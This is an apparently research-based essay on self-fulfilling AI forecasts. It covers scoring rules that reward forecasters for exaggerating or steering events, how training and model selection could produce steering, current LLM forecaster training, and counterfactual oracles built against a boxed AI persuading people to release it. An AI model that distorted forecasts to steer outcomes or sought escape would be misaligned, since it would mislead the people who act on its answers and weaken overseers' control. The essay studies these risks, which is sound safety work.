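A forecast has these effects only if people act on it, and they sometimes act on mistaken ones. On the night of the 2018 congressional elections, the website FiveThirtyEight ran an automated forecast that misread partial vote counts. At about 8:15 p.m., it gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives, which they lost. Westwood and colleagues report that the Republicans' odds on the betting market PredictIt then rose above 50%, and that yields on US government bonds briefly jumped by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. This was a single episode, and the traders were also watching the vote counts. Still, the traders had money at stake, and little else was happening that could explain the jump.

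Telling readers how uncertain a forecast is may do little to change how they respond to it. In the Senate experiment, half the people who saw a vote share also saw a margin of error of two points, and the margin made no difference to their judgements. In the voting game, players who did better on a test of probability reacted to the forecasts much as everyone else did.

Explaining to users how a model reached its answer may not help much either. De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, cite work by Amarasinghe and colleagues in which explanation methods that had seemed useful in simplified tests showed no benefit in realistic ones. Elmer and colleagues note that research suggests simply warning doctors about bias is ineffective.

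How much people can learn about a forecast also depends on how often they ignore it. If doctors in the radiotherapy example overrode the model for a random half of the patients with fast-growing tumours, about 40% of those they treated would survive, compared with 20% of those left untreated. This would halve the harm, and the difference in survival would reveal it. If every doctor followed the model, there would be no treated patients with fast-growing tumours to compare. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* similarly suggests looking for patients who received treatment despite a poor forecast, and giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier forecasts influenced. In practice, doctors don't override models at random. They may treat the patients who look strongest, which would make the treatment seem more effective than it is.

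### Is the forecast to blame, or the way people use it?

The voting game is the clearest evidence that a forecast can have an effect just because people read it. The players saw the forecast directly, with no official in between, and there was no faulty decision rule to correct.

In the radiotherapy example, the centre asked how long each patient would live, but it needed to know how much longer each would live with treatment than without it. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend models that forecast the outcome under each treatment, much as the oracle in the flood example could tell the mayor what would happen if people stayed or left. Such a model would have shown that radiotherapy made no difference for patients with slow-growing tumours and doubled survival for those with fast-growing ones. Building one requires either randomised trials or strong assumptions about why doctors treated some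 past patients and not others.

The policing loop also results largely from misuse, because the software treats the number of crimes officers find as the number that occur. Correcting the records removes most of the problem, at least in the simulations.

Other cases are harder to classify. Fybish and Susnjak describe a bank that predicts a high risk of default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay. The forecast is meant for setting rates according to risk, so the bank can use it as intended and still help cause the default. Withdrawing life support from Hans may also be a sensible and humane response to his prognosis, but it ensures that he dies and that nobody finds out whether the prognosis was right.

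These systems changed events without having any motive to do so. The radiotherapy model only reproduced past survival rates, and the policing software only counted recorded crimes. Their operators can still favour harmful forecasts by accident. A hospital that kept the models whose AUC rose after deployment and scrapped those whose AUC fell would keep the radiotherapy model and scrap the sepsis warning.

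## What does a reward for accuracy teach a forecaster to say?

Unlike the hospital models and the policing software, a forecaster has an incentive to change events if it can predict how people will react to each number it could publish, and publishes the one with the highest expected score. The theory of proper scoring rules has mostly left out this case. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes a 1956 paper by John McCarthy that assumes the forecaster cannot influence the event.

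Without that assumption, publishing a forecast p makes the event's real chance f(p), so the forecaster expects to score S(p, f(p)). The forecast that maximises this expected score is called performatively optimal. Oesterheld and colleagues studied how far that forecast can be from the real chance that results from publishing it.

### Why predictable events pay better

The quadratic score is the easiest to work with. It is minus the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast therefore scores −0.09 if the event happens and −0.49 if it doesn't. If the real chance is q, a forecast of p has an expected score of

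−q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p² = −(p − q)² − q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² penalizes inaccuracy and is zero for an honest forecaster. The term q(1 − q) penalizes uncertainty and applies even to an honest forecaster. This uncertainty penalty is 0.25 for a coin toss, 0.09 for an event with a 90% or 10% chance, and about 0.01 at 99% or 1%. A forecaster whose words affect q can reduce it by moving q further from 0.5, in either direction.

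Every strictly proper scoring rule has this feature. A forecast fixes one score for the case where the event happens and another for the case where it doesn't, so its expected score is a straight line when plotted against q. An honest forecaster picks the line that is highest at the real q, and the highest points of all these lines form a curve that bends upwards like a bowl. The curve has no flat stretches, so at least one of its two ends, where the event is certain to happen or certain not to, is higher than everything in between.

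### A forecast that pays better than the honest one

Suppose a website forecasts whether a fundraising campaign will reach its target. Donors like to back a winner, so each ten percentage points added to the forecast raise the real chance by two points. If the real chance after a forecast of p is f(p) = 0.56 + 0.2p, the only correct forecast is 70%, since 0.56 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.7.

Replacing q with f(p) in the formula above gives the expected score of each possible forecast:

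f(p)(2p − 1) − p² = (0.56 + 0.2p)(2p − 1) − p² = −0.56 + 0.92p − 0.6p².

Its slope is 0.92 − 1.2p, which is zero at p = 0.92/1.2, or about 76.7%. Publishing that number raises the real chance to 0.56 + 0.2 × 0.767, or about 71.3%.

| | Honest forecast | Best-scoring forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Published chance | 70.0% | 76.7% |
| Real chance | 70.0% | 71.3% |
| Penalty for inaccuracy | 0 | 0.0028 |
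| Penalty for uncertainty | 0.2100 | 0.2045 |
| Expected score | −0.2100 | −0.2073 |

The forecaster accepts a small penalty for inaccuracy because exaggerating reduces its penalty for uncertainty by about twice as much. The first step away from honesty improves the score most. Announcing 71% adds only 0.00006 to the inaccuracy penalty, because squaring a small error makes it tiny, but takes 0.0008 off the uncertainty penalty. For the same reason, weakening the forecaster's influence reduces the exaggeration without removing it.

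An earlier paper contains a general formula for cases like this. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, considered forecasts that pull the real chance part of the way towards themselves. If p\* is the correct forecast and α is the influence (0.2 for the campaign), the best forecast under the quadratic score is

p\* + α(2p\* − 1)/(2 − 4α),

provided that α is below one half. If the formula gives more than 100% or less than 0%, the forecaster announces certainty. With an influence of one half or more, it always announces certainty, except in some evenly balanced cases. With the correct forecast held at 70%, stronger influence has these effects:

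| Influence | Best-scoring forecast | Real chance | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72.5% | 70.3% | 2.3 |
| 0.2 | 76.7% | 71.3% | 5.3 |
| 0.3 | 85.0% | 74.5% | 10.5 |
| 0.4 | 100% | 82.0% | 18.0 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 94.0% | 6.0 |

The error shrinks again in the last row because the forecaster has enough influence to bring the real chance close to its claim. An operator who judged forecasters only by their errors would rate the one with an influence of 0.8 above the one with 0.4, even though the first had moved the event's chance much further.

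The forecaster exaggerates if the correct forecast is above 50% and understates if it is below. When people react against the forecast, the forecaster does the opposite. For the navigation app from earlier, with f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, the only correct forecast of a jam is 60%. But the app scores best by forecasting 57.5%, which leads a few more drivers to take the main road and raises the real chance of a jam to about 61.3%.

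### How large can the error be?

For other scoring rules, it helps to look at the forecaster's stake in the event. Let g(p) be the score after announcing p if the event happens, minus the score if it doesn't. With the quadratic score, g(p) = 2p − 1, so a forecaster who has announced 70% is better off by 0.4 if the event happens, and gains from anything that makes it more likely. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if the best-scoring forecast lies strictly between 0% and 100%, and the functions are smooth, it satisfies

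p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p)/g′(p).

Here f′(p) is the forecaster's influence at p, and g′(p) is how quickly the stake changes with the forecast. The left side is the error, so the forecast is honest only if the forecaster has no influence or no stake at p. Under the quadratic and logarithmic scores, the stake is zero only at 50%.

An honest forecast therefore earns the highest reward only by coincidence. The researchers prove that for any strictly proper rule and any forecast strictly between 0% and 100%, there is a response function whose only fixed point is that forecast, but under which a different forecast earns a higher reward. They also show that if a smooth response function is drawn at random, then under mild conditions there is zero probability that a best-scoring forecast strictly between 0% and 100% is also a fixed point.

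The same relationship limits the error. If L is the most that the real chance can move per point of change in the forecast, the error is at most L times the largest absolute value of g/g′. That limit is L/2 for the quadratic score and about 0.22 × L for the logarithmic score. For the campaign, where L is 0.2, the limits are 10 and about 4.5 percentage points. A forecaster rewarded with the logarithmic score would announce about 75.2% and make the real chance about 71.0%, so switching to it helps a little. The quadratic score's limit can't be lowered for any influence up to one half, since the researchers found cases that reach it.

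A forecaster can have a small error and still change events greatly. When L is below one, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the single correct one can be as large as L/(2 − 2L) under the quadratic score, and this limit stops being useful as L approaches one. In one of the paper's examples, the only correct forecast is 80%, but below that level the real chance follows the forecast almost point for point. Announcing 0% makes the real chance 2.4% and earns −0.024 under the quadratic score, the best score available, compared with −0.16 for the correct forecast. An auditor would see an error of 2.4 points and have no reason to suspect that the event would have had an 80% chance under the correct forecast.

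Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts of events with five possible outcomes to see how large errors might be when there are more outcomes. They generated 1,000 random linear response functions, found the forecast with the best quadratic score for each, and dropped 52 runs that took longer than two minutes. They measured differences by squaring the gap in each of the five probabilities, adding the squares and taking the square root.

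| 948 simulated cases | Mean | Middle half of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Error (forecast compared with real chances) | 0.100 | 0.042 to 0.138 |
| Distance from the fixed point | 0.152 | 0.044 to 0.210 |

Moving seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another produces an error of about 0.100. Errors tended to be larger when the forecaster had more influence (a correlation of 0.31) and when the correct forecast was further from an even split (0.41). The second result fits the two-outcome case, where a forecaster who reports 50% has no stake in which outcome occurs.

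These averages show that substantial errors don't require a specially designed example. They are weak evidence of how common such errors would be in practice, because the random functions don't represent any real audience. In these functions, announcing that one outcome is certain leads to random probabilities that may not favour that outcome, and few publishers influence their readers that much.

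### A repair that works for two outcomes

The error depends on g/g′, so an operator can reduce it by choosing a rule whose stake changes quickly relative to its size. Oesterheld and colleagues use exponential scoring rules, in which g(p) is proportional to e^(Kp) for some number K. The ratio g/g′ is then 1/K everywhere, so the error is at most L/K. With K = 20, the fundraising forecaster would announce 71.25% and the real chance would be 70.25%, an error of one point instead of five. The operator can make the error as small as they want by increasing K.

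The drawback is that some mistakes matter far more than others. Under an exponential rule, the penalty for overstating the real chance q by a given amount is proportional to e^(Kq). With K = 20, the same mistake is penalized 28 times as much when the real chance is two thirds as when it is one half, and almost nine million times as much at 90% as at 10%. A person would have little reason to take care over questions where the real chance is low, and Oesterheld and colleagues expect that an AI trained this way might be much worse at forecasting them.

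Every rule with an equally strong guarantee provably has the same problem, even one that only has to cover chances between a quarter and three quarters. To keep the forecaster honest, the pressure to be accurate, g′, has to grow along with the stake, g. But g′ is also the rate at which g grows, so more pressure produces a larger stake, which requires still more pressure, as in compound interest.

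With three outcomes, the repair fails altogether. Consider an election in which one candidate leads two others. The forecaster can expect a higher score if the leader's chance rises, because the result becomes more predictable. Suppose that misreporting how the remaining support divides between the other two would discourage their voters and help the leader. With two outcomes, a forecast can only be too high or too low, and a rule can penalize both errors heavily. A third outcome also allows a "sideways" error, along a line where honest forecasts all earn the same score. The penalty for this error can be smaller than the gain from the shift it causes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any rule the operator picks, some response function creates such an opportunity.

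Splitting the election into three yes-or-no questions and adding up the scores doesn't avoid the problem, because the total is also a proper scoring rule for three outcomes. However, the proof establishes only a low minimum error. When L is 0.2, the minimum is about 0.0025 on the simulations' scale, the same as moving about a fifth of a percentage point between two outcomes. The proof rules out making the error arbitrarily small, but it leaves open whether a practical rule could keep it small enough to ignore.

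### Which correct forecast pays best?

Even if an operator could restrict the forecaster to fixed points, it would still score better at some than at others. The bank in the earlier example has fixed points at a 10%, 60% and 90% chance of a run. Under the quadratic score, an honest forecast of 60% has an expected score of −0.24, while 10% and 90% both get −0.09. The middle point is never the best under any strictly proper rule, because the curve of expected scores for honest forecasts is bowl-shaped and so is always higher at one of the outer two points.

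The 10% and 90% forecasts tie only because of the numbers in this example. If the highest fixed point were 95% instead, a forecaster limited to honest answers would do best by forecasting a 95% chance of a run, because its reward depends on how predictable the outcome is, not on whether the bank survives.

If the forecaster isn't restricted to fixed points, it breaks the tie in favor of the worse outcome, a likely run. Under the quadratic score, its best forecast near the bottom of the scale is about 3%, which makes the real chance 8% and gives an expected score of −0.078. If it instead announces that a run is certain, the real chance is 94.6% and the expected score is −0.054, the highest available. The logarithmic score leads to nearly the same result, with a forecast of about 97% and a real chance of about 94%.

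An exponential rule keeps the forecast close to a fixed point but strengthens the preference among fixed points, because the expected score for an accurate forecast rises with the forecast probability across the whole range. If the rule favours a run, the highest fixed point scores best, and the forecaster reports a 90% chance of a run. If the operator reverses the rule to favour the bank surviving, the forecaster reports 10%. That would work well for this bank, but the operator has to decide in advance which outcome is better, and oracles were meant to avoid that kind of judgement.

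*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes oracles that answer with a set of values instead of a single one, including a version that treats all self-fulfilling values even-handedly. The oracle then no longer has to choose between 10% and 90%, although the paper acknowledges that such answers are hard to elicit with a proper scoring rule.

### Paying only for accuracy

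All of these incentives come from the penalty for uncertainty. An operator could remove it by penalizing the forecaster only for the gap between p and f(p), but the operator sees whether the event happened, not what its chance was. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules, which compare a forecast with a single outcome, cannot guarantee correct forecasts when the forecast may influence the event in any way. One of their solutions is to score the forecaster with an unbiased estimate of the gap, one that is right on average.

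Two outcomes are enough to make such an estimate for a yes-or-no event. Suppose two identical banks in separate towns receive the same published forecast p. The operator records 1 for each bank that suffers a run and 0 for each that doesn't, subtracts each result from p, multiplies the two differences, and penalizes the forecaster by the product. If the runs are independent, the average penalty is exactly (p − f(p))². This removes the uncertainty penalty, so 10%, 60% and 90% all have an average penalty of zero, and the forecaster gains nothing by choosing one over another.

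This works only where the operator can find matching events. Two banks may respond differently to the same forecast, and a panic at one may spread to the other. An election or a war has no matching event. The rule also doesn't help the operator get the better fixed point, since an indifferent forecaster might still report 90%.

Chan instead modeled audits, in which an operator sometimes discovers a misreport and fines the forecaster. The expected fine grows with the size of the misreport. Adding a fine of any size to a proper score reduces the exaggeration but doesn't eliminate it, unless the honest forecast is 0%, 50% or 100%. If the expected fine in the fundraising example equals the squared misreport, the best forecast falls from 76.7% to 72.5%. A fine ten times larger lowers it to 70.4%.

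If the operator pays a fixed fee and relies only on the fine to deter misreporting, the forecaster will be honest because it no longer has any stake in the event. Chan compares this to a salary. But to recognise a misreport, the auditor has to know roughly what the honest number was, and an operator who knew that would have less need of a forecaster. Chan also points out that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm.

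The meaning of "misreport" is also less clear than it appears in the model. Chan counts a forecast as honest if it states the chance of the event before anyone publishes a forecast. This works if forecasts pull the real chance towards themselves, because announcing the original chance then leaves it unchanged. In Chan's other model, extreme forecasts push the real chance towards 50%, as when supporters of an apparently certain winner stay at home. If the original chance was 70%, announcing 70% lowers it to 66.8%, so the supposedly honest forecast is wrong once people have read it. Forecasters in this model also understate chances above 50% instead of exaggerating them, so an operator who doesn't know how the public will react can't tell in which direction to correct the forecast.

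### Where the assumptions may fail

The theory assumes that the forecaster knows the response function and takes it into account. This is a lot to assume when the forecaster's influence is weak. In the fundraising example, exaggerating improves the expected score by less than 0.003, while luck changes the score on any single question by several tenths. A forecaster that learned only by trying out different numbers would need about 50,000 similar questions at each of the two forecasts to clearly distinguish the advantage from chance. A system that understood donors well enough to predict their reactions could work out the advantage without any trials.

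Oesterheld and colleagues also assume that the forecaster has definite beliefs, answers one question at a time, and cares only about its expected score. A forecaster that answers thousands of related questions might choose to score badly on one if its answer made many others easier to predict. Their simple standard of safety treats an incentive to be accurate as good and any other incentive as a problem. They suggest that later work should examine more specific dangers, such as whether a forecaster would try to increase its influence.

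Developers now train language models with these scores. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes forecasting agents whose main reward is the quadratic score. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, cites a fairly small model trained with proper scores that matched the reported accuracy of larger models and was better calibrated. The choice of scoring rule also affects what a model learns. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), researchers trained copies of one model with five different rules on questions about politics, business, science and sport. The copy trained with the quadratic score did best on that score and at ranking events by likelihood, while the copy trained with the logarithmic score did best on the logarithmic score and was the best calibrated.

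The questions in *AlphaBet* and in the five-rule comparison had already been resolved, so the models' forecasts could not change the answers, and the honest forecast also scored best. A model would have an incentive to steer events if developers rewarded it for live forecasts that the public reads. A model trained on old questions could have the same incentive if it had learned to pursue high scores in general and then did so on questions whose answers it could influence. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that a trained model may pursue a different objective from the one its training rewarded, so we can't tell from the scoring rule alone what a forecaster will do once people act on its answers.

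## Would ordinary training produce a forecaster that steers events?

A scoring rule that favours steering does harm only if training rewards the model for steering. Training on old questions doesn't, but if the public reads a model's forecasts before the events happen, the outcomes it learns from include the effects of those forecasts. Whether it then learns to steer depends on how its developers use those outcomes.

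### Learning from outcomes that the forecast changed

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo and three colleagues distinguished performatively optimal forecasts from performatively stable ones. If the outcomes a stable forecast produces are held fixed, no other forecast scores better against them.

For the fundraising website, the optimal forecast is 76.7%, which raises the real chance of success to 71.3%. This forecast is not stable, because a forecast of 71.3% would score better if the real chance stayed at 71.3%. The honest forecast of 70% is stable because it produces a real chance of 70%. Treutlein and Hudson prove that under any strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points, where the forecast p equals the real chance f(p) that it produces. This is because, with the real chance held at f(p), the forecast that scores best is f(p) itself.

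Kehrenberg and colleagues note that stability is much easier to check than optimality. To check stability, an auditor only has to compare a model with the outcomes it produced, whereas confirming that it is optimal requires knowing what every other model would have caused. They call the optimal solution typically more desirable because it has the lowest expected error, but for an oracle it is the more worrying of the two.

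Retraining leads to stable forecasts because fitting each new model to the latest results is the same kind of repeated correction that brought the navigation app to 60%. Even a fundraising website that started at the optimal 76.7% would move to 71.3% and then 70.3%, because its engineers fit each new model to results already recorded.

Retraining also doesn't favour the most predictable fixed point. Suppose the highest fixed point for the bank is 95% instead of 90%, so that f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.95). Under the quadratic score, the expected penalty for reporting 95% is about half that for reporting 10% (0.0475 compared with 0.09). Yet retraining still leads to 10% from any start below 60%. The newspaper could still cause runs, but only because of its starting forecast.

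### What the gradient leaves out

Developers usually train neural networks by gradient descent. They calculate how a small change in each of the model's internal settings would affect the score, then adjust all the settings slightly in the direction that improves it. If the forecast p affects the event, the slope of the expected quadratic score has two parts:

2(f(p) − p) + (2p − 1) × f′(p).

The first part pulls the forecast towards the real chance. The second part, which rewards steering, is the forecaster's stake in the event multiplied by its influence. For the fundraising website at 70%, the first part is zero and the second is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, so the forecaster gains by raising its forecast. At 76.7%, the two parts cancel, at −0.107 and +0.107.

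A stop-gradient makes the training software treat a chosen quantity as a constant when it calculates the slope. If that quantity is the real chance, the second part disappears, and the forecast stops moving only when f(p) = p.

Ordinary training adjusts forecasts without counting their effect on outcomes, even if nobody planned it that way. When a campaign ends, the developers record a 1 for success or a 0 for failure, and the software calculates the slope of the score −(p − outcome)² with respect to p, the forecast probability of success. The calculation treats the recorded outcome as a constant, so the slope is 2(outcome − p). This averages 2(f(p) − p), where f(p) is the probability of success when the forecast is p. Training therefore moves the model towards a fixed point, where p = f(p), even if the public reads all its forecasts.

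Small steps also help where full retraining fails. With the less predictable mayor, repeated revisions alternated between 80% and 10%. A forecaster that moves only a tenth of the way towards the observed frequency each time would settle at the correct 49.4%. Treutlein and Hudson prove that, under mild conditions on the scoring rule, small enough steps lead to a nearby fixed point if the slope of f at that point is below one.

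Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, used small neural networks to test the effect of the gradient. Each network predicted which of eight outcomes would follow each of eight actions, and a simulated decision-maker tended to pick the action with the most attractive forecast. When Hudson let the gradient run through that choice, the networks learned to push the decision-maker towards predictable actions. Their forecasts for the chosen action became more accurate. Their forecasts for the full set of actions improved early on but then got worse, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. When Hudson blocked the gradient in networks that had already learned to steer, they steered less.

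Some kinds of reinforcement learning do account for the forecast's effect on the outcome. In a policy-gradient method, the model tries different answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the website published 70% for some campaigns and 76.7% for others, the higher forecast would score better on average, so training would make it more likely. This would work without access to f, because each score would already include the effect of the forecast.

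Developers now train language-model forecasters with a policy-gradient method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model typically makes several forecasts for the same question, and training compares each one's score with the group's average. Suppose a developer published one of four forecasts and scored all four against the single outcome that followed. If the published forecast made the event more predictable, the other three scores would rise too, and subtracting the average would remove most of the reward for steering. Hudson's competition method uses the same cancellation deliberately. The protection disappears if each forecast has its own audience and outcome.

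### Four ways steering could still arise

Hudson lists four ways a forecaster could come to steer even if nobody deliberately trains it through the effects of its forecasts.

A model might learn to search among possible answers for the one with the highest expected score, or developers could build this search in. For example, a scaffold (ordinary program code around a model) could prompt the model for ten candidate forecasts, prompt it again to predict how each would score if published, and publish the one with the highest predicted score. For the fundraising campaign, the scaffold would choose a forecast close to 76.7%, even if the model answered every question honestly. Searching the web for evidence, as current forecasting systems do, doesn't create this problem, because it doesn't compare the effects of different answers.

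A company could also end up with a forecaster that steers events by choosing among finished models. Suppose two newspapers use ordinary retraining, and one model settles on 10% for the banks in its area while the other settles on 95%. Both are accurate, but the second has the better average score, and a company could see the difference clearly with a little over 200 similar banks for each. In the fundraising example, it takes about 50,000 campaigns to detect the advantage of exaggeration. Selection by score can therefore favour harmful but honest forecasts with much less data than it needs to favour inaccurate ones.

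*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated a related effect with population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner and repeatedly replaces weak ones with altered copies of strong ones. In simple test environments, learners whose own training rewarded only the current step sometimes learned to change the situations they would face later. Treutlein and Hudson see the same risk when developers choose training settings by their total score over a long run. Hudson adds that economic competition could favour companies whose forecasts tend to come true.

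Steering could also come from the way a model generalises. On old questions, several rules produce the same forecasts and earn the same scores, and they come apart only once people read the answers. Suppose the fundraising campaign would have a 62% chance if nobody published a forecast:

| What the model has learned to report | Forecast | Real chance once published |
|---|---|---|
| The chance after people read the forecast | 70.0% | 70.0% |
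| The chance if nobody reads the forecast | 62.0% | 68.4% |
| Whatever will score best | 76.7% | 71.3% |

Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein find it plausible that many training methods produce a model that considers each question on its own and doesn't sacrifice its score on one to improve its scores on others. But they think a model that ignores all the effects of its answers is unlikely to arise by default, and they don't know how to make it more likely. These are judgements about how models generalise, not experimental results.

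Finally, developers might create powerful models without using gradients. An evolutionary method that keeps the programs with the best live scores has no gradient to block, so it rewards steering along with accuracy. Q-learning, which estimates the average score of each possible answer and picks the highest, also rewards steering, even when developers use gradients to make the estimates, because a stop-gradient protects only the calculation it is part of.

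### Knowing that a forecast would come true

A capable model may discover self-fulfilling forecasts without needing examples of them. It could read about Merton's Last National Bank, recognise that it is a trusted forecaster, and infer which forecasts would come true if it announced them. Developers can't prevent this just by training on old questions, because the idea follows from general knowledge about people.

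However, a forecaster can infer that an answer would be self-fulfilling without preferring that answer. Treutlein and Hudson describe an oracle with two parts. One chooses the forecast p that scores best given an estimate q of the real chance, and the other sets q to the chance that would follow from announcing p. Each part takes the other's number as given, so they can settle only where p equals q and p is a fixed point. The second part models the oracle's influence perfectly, but neither part checks whether a forecast of 95% would score better than one of 10%.

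This shows that a system can understand its influence without using it to get a better score, though not that trained models work this way. The choice between 10% and 95% still depends on where the calculation starts and how it proceeds. Treutlein and Hudson also warn that such an oracle might influence outcomes while finding a fixed point, and they consider an oracle safest when it forecasts only things it can't affect.

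*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, applies these concerns to language models, treating a model trained to continue text as a predictor of the world that produced the text. Hudson cites the paper for the worst case, in which a system that wants the world to be predictable has a reason to want people dead, because dead people are easier to predict. However, training a model to continue old text doesn't directly reward a preference for predictability.

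Web pages written after developers release a model are less separate from it, because some of them contain people's reactions to its answers. Training the next model on those pages is a form of retraining, so by itself it should lead towards fixed points, but nobody is checking whether those fixed points are good.

### How developers train forecasters now

Most language-model forecasters learn from events that are already over. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,120 yes-or-no questions that software had written from news articles. For each question, the model saw only articles published before a cutoff date, then gave a probability. A separate model, which never saw the forecasts, looked up the outcome, and the training scored each forecast against it using the logarithmic score. On 293 other questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the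 model's average squared error fell from 0.247 to 0.179, and its calibration error halved.

Other projects use different questions or different ways of giving the model information. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, let a model do its own web searches for more than 2,100 resolved questions from Polymarket, a betting market. *AlphaBet* has a model forecast the same event on several dates as more news comes in, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasting tasks. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) generates training questions from daily news.

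*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models on events that haven't happened yet. At 8 p.m. each day, the system takes about 500 questions that should have answers by the next day, such as how hot it will be in Dallas, and makes four forecasts for each. At 8:30 p.m. the next day, it looks up the answers, scores the forecasts, and uses the scores to update the model. It discards the roughly 36% of questions whose answers aren't available by then. Three small models generally became more accurate over eight days of training.

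This procedure comes close to the loop that could reward steering, but it doesn't include showing the forecasts to the public. Even if it did, the forecasts wouldn't change the weather in Dallas. The risk would be higher with questions about share prices or bank withdrawals, especially if the developers gave different customers different forecasts and scored each forecast separately.

The training signal could create another feedback loop. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, suggest training on later market prices, or on the model's own later forecasts, when an event has no clear outcome yet. If traders had followed the model's first forecast, the later price would partly reflect it. A model rewarded for matching that price could earn more reward by influencing traders, even if forecasts had no effect on the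 event itself.

### Are these forecasters good enough to have influence?

People are more likely to act on forecasts that are usually right, and the best AI forecasters now roughly match human experts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20 points. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in the separate Metaculus Cup in August 2026.

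In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably matched "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records, on its ForecastBench test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the models may be copying prediction markets. An earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable.

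Two newer tests, both with few questions, hid the market prices and reached different results. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, let eight models research questions as of 1 July 2026 while blocking prediction-market sites. On the 54 questions with a market price, six of the models scored about as well as the market, and the best three slightly beat it. Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, gave models a fixed set of search results for 144 questions from September 2026, and all of them did worse than the market. Where the gap was large, it was due much more to missing information than to misreading, which may be why the models in the first test, which could choose their own searches, did better.

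These forecasts are also becoming much easier to get. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. As more people consult the same few models, those models will have more influence on events, which will increase the reward available for steering if their training rewards it.

FutureEval and ForecastBench rank systems by their forecasts of open questions but do not train them. A developer who keeps whichever version ranks highest would still be selecting models by their success on those questions. This is probably harmless while few people act on the forecasts, but once many do, it could favour models whose forecasts steer events.

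Hudson's experiment is direct evidence that training can produce steering, but it used small networks and a gradient designed to reward steering. Turtel and colleagues say they did not evaluate feedback loops after deployment, and *AlphaBet* and Han and colleagues mainly report results on accuracy and calibration. These projects therefore do not show whether their models would choose a forecast for its effects.

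Researchers could test this by telling a trained model how the public will react to each possible forecast, then asking it for a forecast to publish. The fundraising example would be a poor test because Lee and colleagues warn that training on outcomes can itself push forecasts towards 0% or 100%, so an answer of 77% might only show overconfidence. The navigation app would be a better test because its honest forecast of a jam is 60% and its best-scoring forecast is 57.5%, so steering would lower the answer while overconfidence would raise it.

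## Does it help if the AI answers as though nobody will read it, or may give only certain answers?

Developers could try to build a forecaster that has nothing to gain from steering, instead of testing a finished one for it. Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed two such designs. They assumed a worst case in which the machine is arbitrarily intelligent, earns the highest possible reward by escaping from its box, and could give at least one answer that would lead people to let it out.

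Switching the machine off before anyone reads its answer would remove the reward for escaping. It would also make the machine useless, because a good answer would earn nothing either. The two designs try to keep this safety while still rewarding good answers. A counterfactual oracle earns a reward only in the rare cases where nobody reads its answer. A low-bandwidth oracle must choose from a short list of answers that the operator considers safe.

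### One question to a counterfactual oracle

Suppose an operator asks an oracle to forecast a company's profit next year. The oracle stores its forecast. A random draw that the oracle can't predict then determines what happens to the forecast.

For example, in 99 cases out of 100, the operator ends the episode, gives the oracle a reward of zero, and only then reads the forecast. In the remaining case, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure, nobody ever reads the forecast. Instead, an automatic system waits a year, looks up the profit in a source chosen beforehand, and scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule.

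Let E be the event that the forecast is erased before anyone reads it, F the profit and o the forecast. The expected reward is the probability of E multiplied by the expected score S(F, o) given E. The forecast can't affect the draw that decides whether it is erased, and it can't affect the profit when it is erased because nobody has seen it. If the penalty is the squared error, the best forecast is therefore the expected value of F given E, which is the expected profit if nobody reads the forecast. A message that persuaded its readers to release the oracle would earn nothing, because the reward is zero whenever anyone reads the message.

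*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion with a diagram of two copies of the world, one where people read the answer and one where nobody does. The AI's reward depends only on the copy without readers, so the AI has no incentive to influence the real world.

The timing of the draw also matters. Paul Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes a closely related method, in which people decide which cases to score only after the system has answered. If the system can't predict the choice, the scored cases are a fair sample of all cases, so it can't do well on them and badly on the rest. Training on old questions doesn't give this guarantee, because the world may have changed since. Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) similarly describes Armstrong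 and O'Rourke's design as ordinary training that continues indefinitely on live questions, with the correct answers recorded by a process that the oracle's output can't affect.

### A correct forecast for a world without readers

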